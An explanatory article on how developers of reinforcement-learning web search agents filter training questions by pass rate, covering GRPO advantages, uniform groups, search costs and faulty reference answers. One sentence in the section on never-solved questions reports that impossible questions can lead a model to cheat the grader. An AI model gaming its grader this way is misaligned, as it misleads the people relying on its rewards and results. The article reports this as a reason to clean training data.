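# Difficulty filtering and dynamic sampling of questions in web agent reinforcement learning

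## How a web agent learns from questions, and why some questions teach it nothing

A web agent is a language model that answers questions by searching the internet and reading pages. Its developers usually start from an ordinary language model and improve its searching by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, an automatic grader marks each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The training questions have known answers, and their number ranges from about a thousand in some projects to tens of thousands in others.

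Developers rarely train on the whole pool of questions. They remove those that the model always or never answers correctly, and those that it can answer from memory. Some then copy remaining questions to replace the ones removed. Difficulty filtering means choosing questions by how often the model succeeds at them, and dynamic sampling means doing so during training. The main purpose is to save computing time, since questions at either extreme of difficulty use it without changing the model. The choice of questions also affects what kind of behaviour earns reward. Both effects follow from the arithmetic of a single training step.

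### One training step

*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool of questions built for small search agents. One question asks for the engine behind an open-source strategy game to which the creator of Apache Spark, a data-processing program, contributed water physics as an undergraduate. The reference answer, which is stored for the grader to use, is Pyrogenesis. To reach it by research, an agent has to find out who created Spark, then which game that person worked on, then which engine the game runs on.

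The policy, which is the model in its current state of training, works through such a question in a loop. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) describes a typical version from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. In each round the policy writes a short piece of reasoning, chooses an action and receives the result. A search returns ten results per query, each with a title, a snippet and an address. A page visit returns a summary, which a second language model writes to suit the goal the agent stated for the visit. The loop ends when the agent gives its final answer, and *WebSailor* allows at most 30 tool calls. A rollout is one complete attempt, including all its searches, page visits and the final answer.

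For every question in the batch, the software runs several rollouts from the same policy. These rollouts form a group of size G. Li and colleagues use groups of 8, as do *TRACE* (2026) and *VSearcher* (2026), two later projects on search agents. Coelho and colleagues mostly use 4. The rollouts in a group differ because a language model draws each word at random from a probability distribution. One rollout may go straight to the biography of Spark's creator while another spends ten searches on lists of strategy games.

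Once a rollout ends, an LLM judge (a language model that acts as grader) compares the final answer with the reference answer. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Developers prefer a judge to exact text matching because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The reward does not depend on how the agent found the answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful investigation. This is a weakness, but it also makes the training data easier to produce. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method needs no expert demonstrations, only questions, reference answers and a reliable way to compare the two.

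The step ends with an update to the model's weights. For each rollout, the software computes an advantage, which is how far the rollout's score is above or below its group's average. It then changes the weights to make every token (a word or word fragment) more probable in rollouts with a positive advantage and less probable in rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The update covers only text the model wrote, so the software masks out search results and page summaries, which come from outside. The next batch of questions then runs with the new weights.

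### The advantage, and why a uniform group adds nothing

Most of these projects compute advantages by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. Its formula is:

advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages of the two correct rollouts add up to +3.46, and those of the six wrong ones to −3.46. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that advantages sum to zero in every group, so a rollout can have a positive advantage only if another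 in its group has a negative one.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage of a success is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts, here √(6/2). A success therefore weighs more the rarer it is in its group, and a lone success weighs the most. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G, and the two advantages then become 1.62 and −0.54. Scoring a wrong answer as 0 or −1 gives the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or stretch of the reward scale.

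Now suppose all eight rollouts are wrong. Every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator in the formula is 0. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, and every numerator is again 0. The standard deviation is also 0 in both cases, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this in one of two ways. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, and *ExTra* (2026) sets the advantages to zero by convention. Either way, every advantage is exactly zero in a uniform group, meaning one whose rollouts all receive the same reward.

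The policy gradient, the direction in which the update moves the model's weights, is a sum over rollouts. Each term is the rollout's advantage multiplied by the direction that would make that rollout more likely, so a group whose advantages are all zero adds nothing to the sum. *ExTra* notes an exception for versions of GRPO that include a KL penalty, a separate term that holds the model close to an earlier reference copy of itself whatever the rewards are. *DAPO* (2025), a system for mathematical reasoning that introduced dynamic sampling under that name, leaves the penalty out, and *VSearcher* disables it. Without the penalty, a uniform group has no effect on the direction of the update.

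When the judge gives all eight rollouts the same verdict, GRPO learns nothing from them, because it scores each rollout relative to the others in its group. The verdicts still carry some information. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, could use it because it trains a second network, which GRPO lacks, to predict how much reward to expect. A group that did uniformly better than predicted could therefore still change the model. *Advantage Collapse* reports that the usual charts of loss and accuracy can look stable while the updates have stopped doing anything useful, so a developer may not notice the problem.

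Whether a group is uniform depends on the whole reward, and many projects reward more than correctness. Li and colleagues give the answer a weight of 0.9 and correct formatting a weight of 0.1. If all eight rollouts in a group answer wrongly and one also breaks the format, seven receive a reward of 0.1 and one receives 0. The standard deviation is small but positive, so the formula gives the malformed rollout an advantage of −2.65, the same as for a single wrong answer in a group with seven correct ones. The training objective of Li and colleagues excludes such a group because it includes only groups with at least one correct and at least one wrong answer.

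Other developers deliberately add variation to the rewards. *One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives correct rollouts a bonus for unused searches and weights the bonus more heavily on questions that the group mostly solves. A group of eight correct answers can then still produce an update, provided the rollouts differ in how often they searched. The model learns from such a group to search less, which is sensible for an agent on a budget but different from learning how to find the answer.

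### How often a question yields a mixed group

A mixed group contains both correct and wrong rollouts, and with a plain right-or-wrong reward only mixed groups produce learning. How often one occurs depends on the question's true pass rate p, the probability that a single rollout by the current policy is correct. If the rollouts are independent, all G are correct with probability p^G, because G separate events of probability p must all happen. All G are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. These two outcomes cannot occur together, and every other outcome is a mixed group. Therefore:

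chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Coelho and colleagues state the same result from the other side, as the chance of a uniform group. The formula gives these values for three group sizes in common use:

| True pass rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 57% | 81% |

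The table is symmetrical, so a question that the model solves nine times in ten wastes as many groups as one that it solves once in ten. Questions near the middle almost never waste a group. With G = 8, a question that the model can solve once in twenty attempts produces eight failures about two times in three, and each of those groups looks the same as a group from an unsolvable question. In a batch of 128 such questions, about 43 groups would be mixed, and the other 85 groups, about 680 rollouts, would not change the model.

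Moving from 8 to 16 rollouts helps most where success is rare. At p = 0.01 the chance of a mixed group nearly doubles, while at p = 0.5 it barely rises. But the larger group uses twice as many rollouts, and splitting them into two separate groups of 8 produces more mixed groups. At p = 0.1, two groups of 8 give 1.14 mixed groups on average, against 0.81 from a single group of 16. The benefit of a larger group is that sixteen failures are better evidence than eight that a question is too hard for the agent.

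Coelho and colleagues measured something close to this trade-off with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Their software returns questions with uniform groups to the pool for a later attempt. With groups of 4 instead of 8, about 17% more of the questions that had looked too hard later gave a mixed group, as did about 23% more of those that had looked too easy. One would expect this if smaller groups are more often uniform by chance. Final accuracy was the same with half as many rollouts. This is one comparison at a small scale, and returning rejected questions to the pool probably reduced the effect of misjudging them.

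The formula assumes that rollouts are independent, which is a less safe assumption for web agents because rollouts on the same question run at about the same time and use the same search service. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *OffSeeker* that training sends bursts of search requests that risk hitting rate limits or failing, and they mark any attempt that runs past ten minutes as a failure. Temporary problems with the search service can therefore turn a mixed group into eight failures that don't reflect the question's difficulty.

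Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, measured this waste in models learning to call software functions, a related but simpler skill than web research. Only about 20% of the questions gave mixed rewards, in both the single-turn and multi-turn settings. The developers had already removed questions that were clearly too easy or too hard from the single-turn set. For search agents, Coelho and colleagues report that the share of sampled questions answered correctly on every attempt rose to about 35% with their 1.7-billion-parameter model and nearly 50% with a 4-billion-parameter one. These shares are somewhat inflated because their software removes questions once they have been used in an update, which leaves behind those whose attempts all got the same reward. Still, both models trained on the same pool, and many more of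 the questions were easy for the larger one, so a question's pass rate depends on the policy as well as the question.

*DAPO* explains that uniform groups left in the batch also shrink the overall gradient and make it more sensitive to noise, because fewer questions than planned determine the update.

### Why the waste costs more for web agents

In mathematics, a rollout is a single stretch of text that the model writes without waiting for anything. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a description of Apple's training software, reports that checking only the final answer takes tens of milliseconds. *DAPO* can sample 16 rollouts on each of 512 questions in one round. If a third of those groups turn out uniform, the developer has lost only some text generation.

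A web agent's rollout is much longer than a rollout in mathematics, and it depends on outside services. *TRACE* allows up to 60 tool turns per rollout. *VSearcher* allows 30 tool calls and sets a time limit of two and a half hours, which its developers chose because running many rollouts in parallel slows each one down. *LongSearchEval* (2026) tested 16 models on long search tasks and found average lengths of about 18 to 36 rounds, depending on the model, with 8 to 18 different pages opened. Rollouts in training are often shorter than in this evaluation.

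The searches also cost money. Zhou and colleagues, who developed OffSeeker, measured this in a trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, 128 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees at $1 per thousand calls, or roughly seven searches per rollout and five and a half cents per group of eight rollouts. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 graphics processors, or 10 to 15 processor-minutes per group. On these figures, the search fees for a single uniform group are small, and the machine time may well be the larger loss. The fees add up over a full training run. From published settings and an assumed 15 searches per question, the same researchers estimate more than $2,900 for the agent WebExplorer and more than $4,300 for another agent, DeepDive.

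Search fees grow with the number of searches per rollout and the length of training. *ZeroSearch* (2025) counted about 64,000 search requests in a 200-step run with 64 questions per step and 5 rollouts each, or one search per rollout, and already considered the cost a barrier to larger runs. It replaced the search engine with a language model that imitates one. Coelho and colleagues train against a fixed snapshot of the web. *MTA-Agent* (2026) stored the results of earlier searches and returned the closest stored match to each new query, or an error if nothing was similar enough. All three approaches remove the search fee for a wasted group, but its rollouts still use processor time.

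Rollouts also vary greatly in length, which makes the waste worse. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ten Turns*, trained a 32-billion-parameter agent with a limit of 128 turns and found that the longest rollouts took dozens more tool calls than the shortest and generated up to a hundred times as many tokens. If the software waits for a whole batch to finish before it updates the model, most of the processors stand idle until the slowest rollout ends. If half the groups then turn out to be uniform, a developer who sends out new questions to replace them may have to wait through a second such round. Gao and colleagues avoided the waiting by letting rollouts and updates run independently, but their training still took about 16,000 processor-hours. *FALCA* (2026) sets a time limit on each rollout so that one slow page cannot hold up the others. Li and colleagues kept the simpler synchronous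 design and stopped after 50 steps, mainly because training was too slow.

For the function-calling models that Liu and colleagues studied, the update can take three to five times as much computation as the rollouts, so running a group that turns out to be useless adds relatively little computation. For a web agent, the rollouts are the slow part, and a group can't be identified as uniform until all its rollouts have finished.

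### Where developers intervene

Developers can act at four points.

- Before training, a closed-book test puts each question to a model with its search tools switched off and removes those it can answer, because a question that the model half remembers can yield mixed groups in which recall earns the reward.
- Also before training, developers run a model on each question several times and keep only the questions whose pass rate falls within a chosen band, such as the rule of Gao and colleagues that a model must solve a question at least once in 16 attempts but less than half the time.
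- During training, the software drops uniform groups as they appear and refills the batch, with new questions in DAPO and with copies of the batch's own mixed groups in DUPO, the method of Li and colleagues.
- As training goes on, developers can update the pool itself, retiring some questions and giving rejected ones another chance, since a question that was hopeless for an early policy may be within reach of a later one.

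## Choosing questions by pass rate before training

Projects that screen questions by pass rate before training differ in which model attempts the questions, how many attempts each question gets, and what range of pass rates they keep. These choices affect what kind of question the agent trains on.

The number of correct answers only estimates a question's pass rate and does not show why attempts failed. A question that needs forty searches and one with a wrong reference answer can both have zero correct answers in eight attempts.

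### The procedure in one project

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a search agent in unusual detail. Amazon researchers trained Rufus-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages, the seventh of which was web search. The questions for that stage come from MiroVerse, a public collection of questions with reference answers. The researchers first removed questions that need images, along with whole parts of the collection whose questions a stand-in model almost never solved, which left 36,614 candidates.

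The model then attempted every candidate eight times with its tools switched off, and the researchers removed each question that it answered correctly even once. This closed-book test removed about a quarter of the set, leaving roughly 27,000 questions. The same model then attempted each remaining question eight times with a search engine, a page reader and a Python interpreter. It never solved 15.5% of them and solved 31.4% on every attempt. In training, both kinds of question would tend to produce groups of attempts that all fail or all succeed. The researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly one, two or three times out of eight, which left about 2,200, or 6% of the original candidates.

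Qwen3-32B graded these attempts and later judged answers during training, where the reward also gives partial credit and requires at least two successful tool calls. If the model wrongly accepts an answer during screening, it will probably accept the same answer again during training.

The upper limit of the band seems to have removed about as many questions as the exclusion of uniform results did. About 53% of the questions had mixed results, but the researchers kept only 2,200, or about 8% of 27,000. If the second round of attempts covered all 27,000, they discarded the roughly 45% that had four to seven correct answers. If it covered only part of the set, the share would be smaller. These questions would not have wasted computing time, since a question that the model solves half the time gives a mixed group of eight 99% of the time. Chang and colleagues wanted questions that were hard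 but that the model had shown it could solve. Another likely reason for a low upper limit is that pass rates rise during training. A question that starts at 70% may soon be solved on every attempt, while one that starts at 20% can keep producing mixed groups for longer.

Screening 27,000 questions with eight attempts each takes about 216,000 rollouts with working tools. The training run that followed lasted 40 steps of 512 rollouts, or about 20,000 in all. Unless the second round covered only a small part of the set, Chang and colleagues therefore used about ten times as many rollouts to choose the questions as to train on them. Without a filter, roughly half of the training rollouts would have gone to uniform groups, so the screening used more rollouts than it saved. It is still worthwhile if a developer reuses the chosen questions for many runs, or if the choice improves what the agent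 learns. A developer could also reduce the number of rollouts by stopping early. Four correct answers already put a question above this band, so a question that the model always solves needs only four attempts.

Some developers remove only easy questions. The survey of deep research systems by Li and colleagues describes WebPuzzle, a question set whose developers tag each question by whether a model solves it within a given number of attempts and use the tags to remove easy ones. WebSailor, by a different Li and colleagues, removes only the questions that its model solves in all eight attempts.

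### Which model makes the attempts

Chang and colleagues measured pass rates with the policy itself, as it was just before search training. Apart from sampling error, the pass-rate band therefore accurately reflects how hard the questions are in the first training steps. It also makes the question set specific to that model. Coelho and colleagues found that many more questions in the same pool were easy for a larger model, so a developer who switches models has to repeat the screening.

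Gao and colleagues instead counted the attempts of a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning on the same questions. Their agent, ASearcher, draws partly on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two public collections of questions that require combining facts from more than one article. They trained a model on the full set of 304,000 questions and then generated 16 responses to each question with it. They dropped a question if the model:

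- never answered it correctly,
- answered it correctly at least half the time, or
- found a correct answer with at most one search.

About 16,000 questions remained, or 5%.

The earlier round of training changes which questions the filter selects. An untrained model may fail a question only because it has not yet learned to use the search tool, and such failures become rarer with training. The questions left in the band are therefore ones that a full round of reinforcement learning did not make easy. However, the pass rates were measured on the screening model, and Gao and colleagues then trained new agents, starting from models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. If the screening model solves a question 30% of the time, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model might solve it 5% of the time, and then only about a third of its groups of eight attempts would include both a success and a failure.

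The rule about searches is useful because questions with the same pass rate can differ in how much research they reward. For example, the model might answer one question correctly on 5 of 16 attempts by guessing from the first page of results, and another on 5 of 16 attempts after ten searches each. Only the second rewards research. For the 32-billion-parameter agent, Gao and colleagues raised the requirement to at least five tool calls in a second stage of training.

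Yoon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HybridResearcher*, trained an agent with 4 billion parameters on tasks that need both a database query and a web search. Much larger models first attempted synthetic tasks, and their correct attempts became examples for an imitation learning stage. The roughly 21,000 tasks they failed to solve became candidates for reinforcement learning. The researchers then filtered out tasks that were always or never solved in preliminary rollouts, used a data-quality agent to remove tasks with ambiguous answers or inconsistent evidence, and balanced the types of task. About 700 tasks, or 3%, remained. This reduction combines the effects of all three filters, so it does not show how many tasks had an unsuitable pass rate.

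Comparing two models can reveal faulty questions that one model's pass rate hides. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) ran a weak model and a strong model 16 times each on every problem in a set of reasoning problems without web search. It dropped problems that the weak model consistently solved and flagged those that the strong model never solved as likely to be ambiguous, mislabelled or unsuitable for this kind of training. It also treated a problem as anomalous if the weak model did better on it than the strong one, which typically happens when the weak model keeps giving the stored answer while the strong model reaches a different one.

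Reflection, which develops the open model Beam, uses a similar rule for web search. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its engineers kept a question if a strong model's pass rate exceeded a weak model's by at least 12.5 percentage points (one extra success in eight attempts), or if the weak model never solved it. The engineers explain that when a weak model outperforms a strong one, the question is often faulty, for example because its reference answer is plausible but incorrect.

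The gap favours questions that a stronger model is more likely to solve. But the second half of the rule keeps every question that the weak model never solves, including those that the strong model never solves either. Most questions with wrong reference answers are in this group. If both models pass these questions only when the judge makes a mistake, which happens 2% of the time, a weak model with eight attempts scores zero on about 85% of them, and the rule keeps those. Reflection therefore depends on separate checks to remove faulty questions.

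In other stages of Rufus-Air's training, Chang and colleagues used two models to filter problems. For mathematics and science, a strong model had to solve each problem at least once, as evidence that it had a solution. They then used the policy's own pass rate, with a ceiling of 80%, to judge whether the problem was at a suitable level. For programming, they kept problems that the policy had failed in all four trial attempts, since later attempts might succeed and the strong model had already passed the tests. In the search stage, they used only the policy and removed any question it failed eight times, even if a better agent could have answered it.

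### What the never-solved questions are

A rule that requires at least one success removes every question the model never solved, although these questions fail for different reasons. Some are just hard, and the model would solve them with more attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) shows how often this can happen with reasoning problems. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found 448 problems that only the trained versions had solved. Given new attempts, the original models solved 244 of them (54%), so their earlier failures on those 244 were partly bad luck.

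Other questions have a reference answer that is wrong or out of date. Gao and colleagues name incorrectly labelled answers as one source of uniform groups, and they describe HotpotQA as an outdated dataset. They also note that online sources disagree about how many medals China won at the 2012 Olympics, because officials later disqualified athletes for doping. Some sources give 38 gold, 27 silver and 22 bronze, and others give 39, 31 and 22. If a dataset stored the outdated count, an agent that researched the question properly would fail every time.

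A question can also depend on pages that the agent cannot reach. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this happens because search engines do not all index the same pages and because some pages are behind a test that blocks automated visitors. A question that is unsolvable with one search tool may therefore be easy with another. Chang and colleagues used a cheaper search service for training than for evaluation, so some of their 15.5% may be questions that were impossible only because of the cheaper service.

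Finally, the screening itself can misjudge difficulty. Reflection's engineers warn that formatting errors or missing context can make a sound task look too hard. An unreliable judge can have the same effect by rejecting correct answers because of their wording.

A pass rate alone can't distinguish difficult questions from flawed ones. Reflection's engineers sampled several rollouts for each question, extracted the answers that appeared repeatedly, and had a model compare the most common alternative with the reference answer. If the model preferred the alternative, the reference was probably wrong. If both answers met the conditions in the question, the question was underspecified, and if neither did, it was contradictory. The engineers dropped the question in all three cases. The method works because attempts at a sound but difficult question are likely to fail in different ways, while attempts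 at a question with a wrong reference answer tend to agree on some other answer.

Discarding all of these questions is an easy way to clean the data if most are faulty, but if most are sound, it removes the ones from which a stronger agent would learn most. Chang and colleagues' figure of 15.5% gives the size of this group but not the share that is faulty. Impossible questions are also worth removing because they can lead a model to look for ways to cheat the grader, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* notes.

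### How a few attempts misplace questions

A pass rate from eight attempts is a rough measurement. If a question's true pass rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in n attempts is:

chance of k successes = (number of ways to choose k of the n attempts) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The chance that a question falls in Rufus-Air's band is the sum of this expression for one, two and three successes out of eight. For a question with a true pass rate of 30%, the three terms are 0.198, 0.296 and 0.254, which add up to about 75%. For ASearcher's band, the sum covers one to seven successes out of 16 and ignores ASearcher's extra rule about searches.

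| True pass rate | Chance of 1 to 3 successes in 8 | Chance of 1 to 7 successes in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 56% | 81% |
| 30% | 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 36% | 40% |
| 70% | 6% | 3% |

Rufus-Air's filter keeps questions with a measured pass rate from 12.5% to 37.5%. It wrongly drops a question with a true pass rate of 30% one time in four, usually because the model happened to succeed four or more times. It also wrongly keeps, 36% of the time, a question with a true pass rate of 50%, but this does little harm because such questions nearly always give mixed groups.

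Errors at the lower edge of the pass-rate range are more wasteful. A third of the questions with a true pass rate of 5% pass the filter after a lucky success. Chang and colleagues train with groups of 16 rollouts, and at a 5% pass rate only 56% of such groups contain both successes and failures. The agent learns nothing from the remaining groups, even though their rollouts may run to 100 tool calls.

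Chang and colleagues acknowledge a similar error in their programming stage, where they removed problems that the policy solved on all four trial attempts. Under this rule, a problem with a true pass rate of 80% would be removed 41% of the time.

Sampling also lets through some questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose every attempt at such a question gives an answer that differs from the reference, but the judge mistakenly accepts 2% of these answers. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is then 1 − 0.98^8, so about 15% of such questions pass a filter that requires a single success. With 16 attempts, the figure rises to 28%. More attempts measure difficulty better, but they make this filter worse at catching wrong reference answers.

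If a developer required two successes in 16 attempts, only about 4% of the questions with wrong reference answers would get through. But the stricter rule would also remove many of the hard questions, since only 19% of sound questions with a true pass rate of 5% would get through, down from 56%.

A hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions shows the combined effect. In this pool, 100 questions have wrong reference answers. Of the other 900, 300 have a true pass rate of 90%, 300 of 50%, 200 of 30% and 100 of 5%. Rufus-Air's band would keep about 306 questions, 15 of them with wrong reference answers, so the share of wrong answers would fall from 10% to 5%. The share would fall less if the pool had fewer easy questions, because the band removes almost all easy questions and would have fewer to remove.

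The 2% figure is an assumption, and the true rate varies by question. A judge can be wrong much more often when a question's common wrong answers look like its reference answer. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a judge that has to tell *Charles III* from *Charles Emmanuel III*. For training rewards, they had the judge vote five times and used the majority verdict. The errors in these votes are not independent, since a judge that confuses two similar names once is likely to do so again. If they were independent and each vote were wrong 2% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 attempts, and almost no question with a wrong reference answer would survive. Reflection instead dropped any question on which its judge gave inconsistent verdicts.

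### Ambiguous questions fall inside the band

A pass-rate filter is less likely to remove an ambiguous question than one with a wrong reference answer. Suppose three answers fit a question equally well, but the dataset stores only one. A competent agent that finds each answer equally often has a pass rate of one in three, which is inside Rufus-Air's band, so the question passes the filter about 70% of the time. In training, it then produces groups with both successes and failures, but the outcome of each attempt depends on which acceptable answer the agent found first.

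Methods for making questions harder tend to create such cases. WebSailor builds its synthetic questions from networks of linked facts taken from real websites, then blurs the details. For example, an exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", and a named institution becomes one whose founder's name begins with F. This stops the agent from finding the answer with a single search, but it also means that more people, places and works fit the description.

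One example question from Li and colleagues asks for a musical piece closely associated with a South American capital. Its lyricist later received a local civic honour, and its composer trained at an arts institution in western Colombia. The stored answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", which is also the name of a street in Paris. A piece of that name may exist, but the clues do not obviously point to it, and another song could fit them just as well. In a second example, the agent has to match the year of a writer's death to the last year of a scientific chronology, but the question gives the date of death only as "around the mid-5th century".

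Li and colleagues report that human researchers could not solve these questions within two hours, and they present this as evidence of difficulty. It also means that a person cannot easily confirm that the stored answer is correct or that it is the only correct one.

Gao and colleagues, who blur their own synthetic questions in a similar way, warn that blurring can loosen a question's conditions so much that its answer is no longer unique. To measure a synthetic question's difficulty, they have a language model answer it several times without tools, and they then check whether any of the answers that differ from the reference could also be valid. This check only covers answers that the model produced without searching, and an agent with a search engine may find other valid ones.

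Beam's comparison of a strong and a weak model filters out some ambiguous questions. If a question has three valid answers, a stronger agent is no more likely to pick the stored one, so both models should score about the same. But with eight attempts each, the strong model would still score at least 12.5 points higher by chance about 40% of the time. That is better than Rufus-Air's band, which lets in 70% of such questions, but it leaves many in the set. Reflection tests for ambiguity more directly and precisely by having a model compare the reference answer with a common alternative.

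Later users of a dataset may have to clean it again. *BranPO* (2026), which presents a training method for search agents, uses ASearcher's data after filtering out invalid questions. That dataset includes both Gao and colleagues' synthetic questions and the questions they chose by pass rate, so the invalid ones may not have come through the pass-rate filter.

### A test of several bands

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several pass-rate bands and also trained without a filter. Their experiments concern written answers to open-ended requests, not web agents. A judge grades each answer against a rubric, a list of specific criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The researchers normally kept questions on which the starting model's pass rate was between 20% and 50%.

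They trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on three bands. They then tested it on the hard prompts and the creative-writing prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of response quality, and on PLawBench, a test of legal reasoning in Chinese.

| Training questions | Number | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Pass rate 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
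| Pass rate 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Pass rate 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

The usual band did best on both parts of ArenaHard, and the easiest band did best on legal reasoning. In a separate comparison, removing the filter lowered the score on hard prompts from 76.5 to 69.7 and the score on creative writing from 58.9 to 56.1. The model had scored 71.0 on hard prompts before training, so training without a filter made it slightly worse on them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having a filter matters considerably more than its exact limits.

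The evidence is stronger for the first half of this conclusion than for the second. The two comparisons used different models as judges, and their scores are not on the same scale. On hard prompts, the full method gained 5.5 points over the starting model with the first judge but only 2.6 with the second, so a 1.3-point difference between bands in the second comparison is half of the whole gain. On creative writing, the 10–30% band gained only 0.7 points, compared with 5.1 for the usual band. The 10–30% band also contained fewer than half as many questions, so its poor result may come from having less data and not from the difficulty of the questions.

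The result carries over to web agents only in part. A rubric gives partial credit, so two imperfect answers can still receive different rewards, and fewer groups are uniform than with a right-or-wrong reward. A web agent should therefore lose less from an unfiltered pool than Zhang and colleagues' model did, at least in wasted rollouts. A rubric also has no single reference answer that can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that questions with very low pass rates were disproportionately noisy, which fits the pattern of faulty questions having the lowest pass rates.

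Rufus-Air, by several of the same Amazon researchers, used a lower pass-rate band for web search, from 12.5% to 37.5%. This covers most of the 10–30% band, which did worst on both parts of ArenaHard, and it left even fewer questions. The search agent still improved by 3.0 to 5.4 points on three search benchmarks. That gain came from the whole search stage, including the reward and training method, so it does not show whether a higher band with more questions would have done better.

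## Removing questions the model can answer without searching

A pass rate counts correct answers regardless of how the model reached them. Language models learn many facts from internet text during their original training, so a model can answer some questions without opening a page. Closed-book tests, such as the one in Rufus-Air, are meant to remove these questions.

Models can answer a large share of some question sets without searching. Gao and colleagues tested models on public test questions without giving them any tools. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, correctly answered 31% of a sample from HotpotQA and 60% of TriviaQA. QwQ-32B, a larger model that reasons at length before answering, correctly answered 40% and 76%.

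### What a remembered answer does to training

Suppose the policy can sometimes answer a question from memory and makes eight attempts at it. Four rollouts answer from memory, and three are right. The other four search first, and two are right. The mean reward is 5/8, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one has −1.29. The advantages sum to +1.03 for the four rollouts that used memory and −1.03 for the four that searched. The update therefore makes answering from memory more likely and searching less likely, because a correct answer earned the same reward either way and the rollouts that searched were correct less often.

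Searching can lower the chance of success because every extra step can go wrong. A page may fail to load, a source may be out of date, or the rollout may reach its limit on tool calls before it has an answer. A rollout that answers without searching avoids these risks and uses less computing time.

Training can push a model towards or away from search, depending on whether searching or answering from memory succeeds more often. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a reward for answer accuracy alone. The share of rollouts without any search fell to nearly zero by step 50, and agents trained this way searched on every question they could have answered from memory. The set-up favoured searching, because the agents used a stored copy of Wikipedia, which is more dependable than the live web, and the starting models knew relatively little. The smallest, with 3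 billion parameters, answered 23% of the test questions correctly without searching and 46.5% after training with search.

Questions the model can answer from memory give a poor training signal even when the agent searches. A rollout with badly chosen queries and irrelevant pages can still end in the correct answer, and the update then reinforces all the text the model wrote, including the bad queries. A reward that requires tool calls does not prevent this. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu et al., 2025) warns that a model trained on such questions may seem to benefit from search while relying on what it already knew, and may then fail on questions that are new to it.

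Screening by pass rate removes only some of the questions a model can answer without searching. A question that the policy always answers from memory has a pass rate near 100%, so most pass-rate bands exclude it, but one that it only sometimes answers from memory can fall inside the band. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on web questions alongside mathematics, science and data tables, and kept questions with intermediate pass rates so that training would give an informative signal. An intermediate rate can come from research that sometimes works, memory that sometimes works, or both.

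A low pass-rate band makes the problem worse, because the harder a question is to research, the larger the share of its reward that goes to rollouts that could have succeeded from memory alone. Suppose the policy recalls an answer in 10% of rollouts and its research succeeds in 20%. If the two are independent, the pass rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, and memory alone would have been enough in 10 of every 28 successes, or 36%. If research succeeds in only 5% of rollouts, the pass rate is 14.5% and memory would have been enough in 69% of successes. Both pass rates fall inside Rufus-Air's band of 12.5% to 37.5%.

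### The tests in use

Zheng and colleagues test each question on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they are about to train. They ask for a short answer, sample ten responses, and drop the question if any response contains the reference answer. The questions come from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Those in the last two datasets mostly need a single web page. Before this test, a separate model removes questions that are harmful, depend on opinion or have answers that change over time. After both steps, 80,000 questions remain, three quarters of them from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

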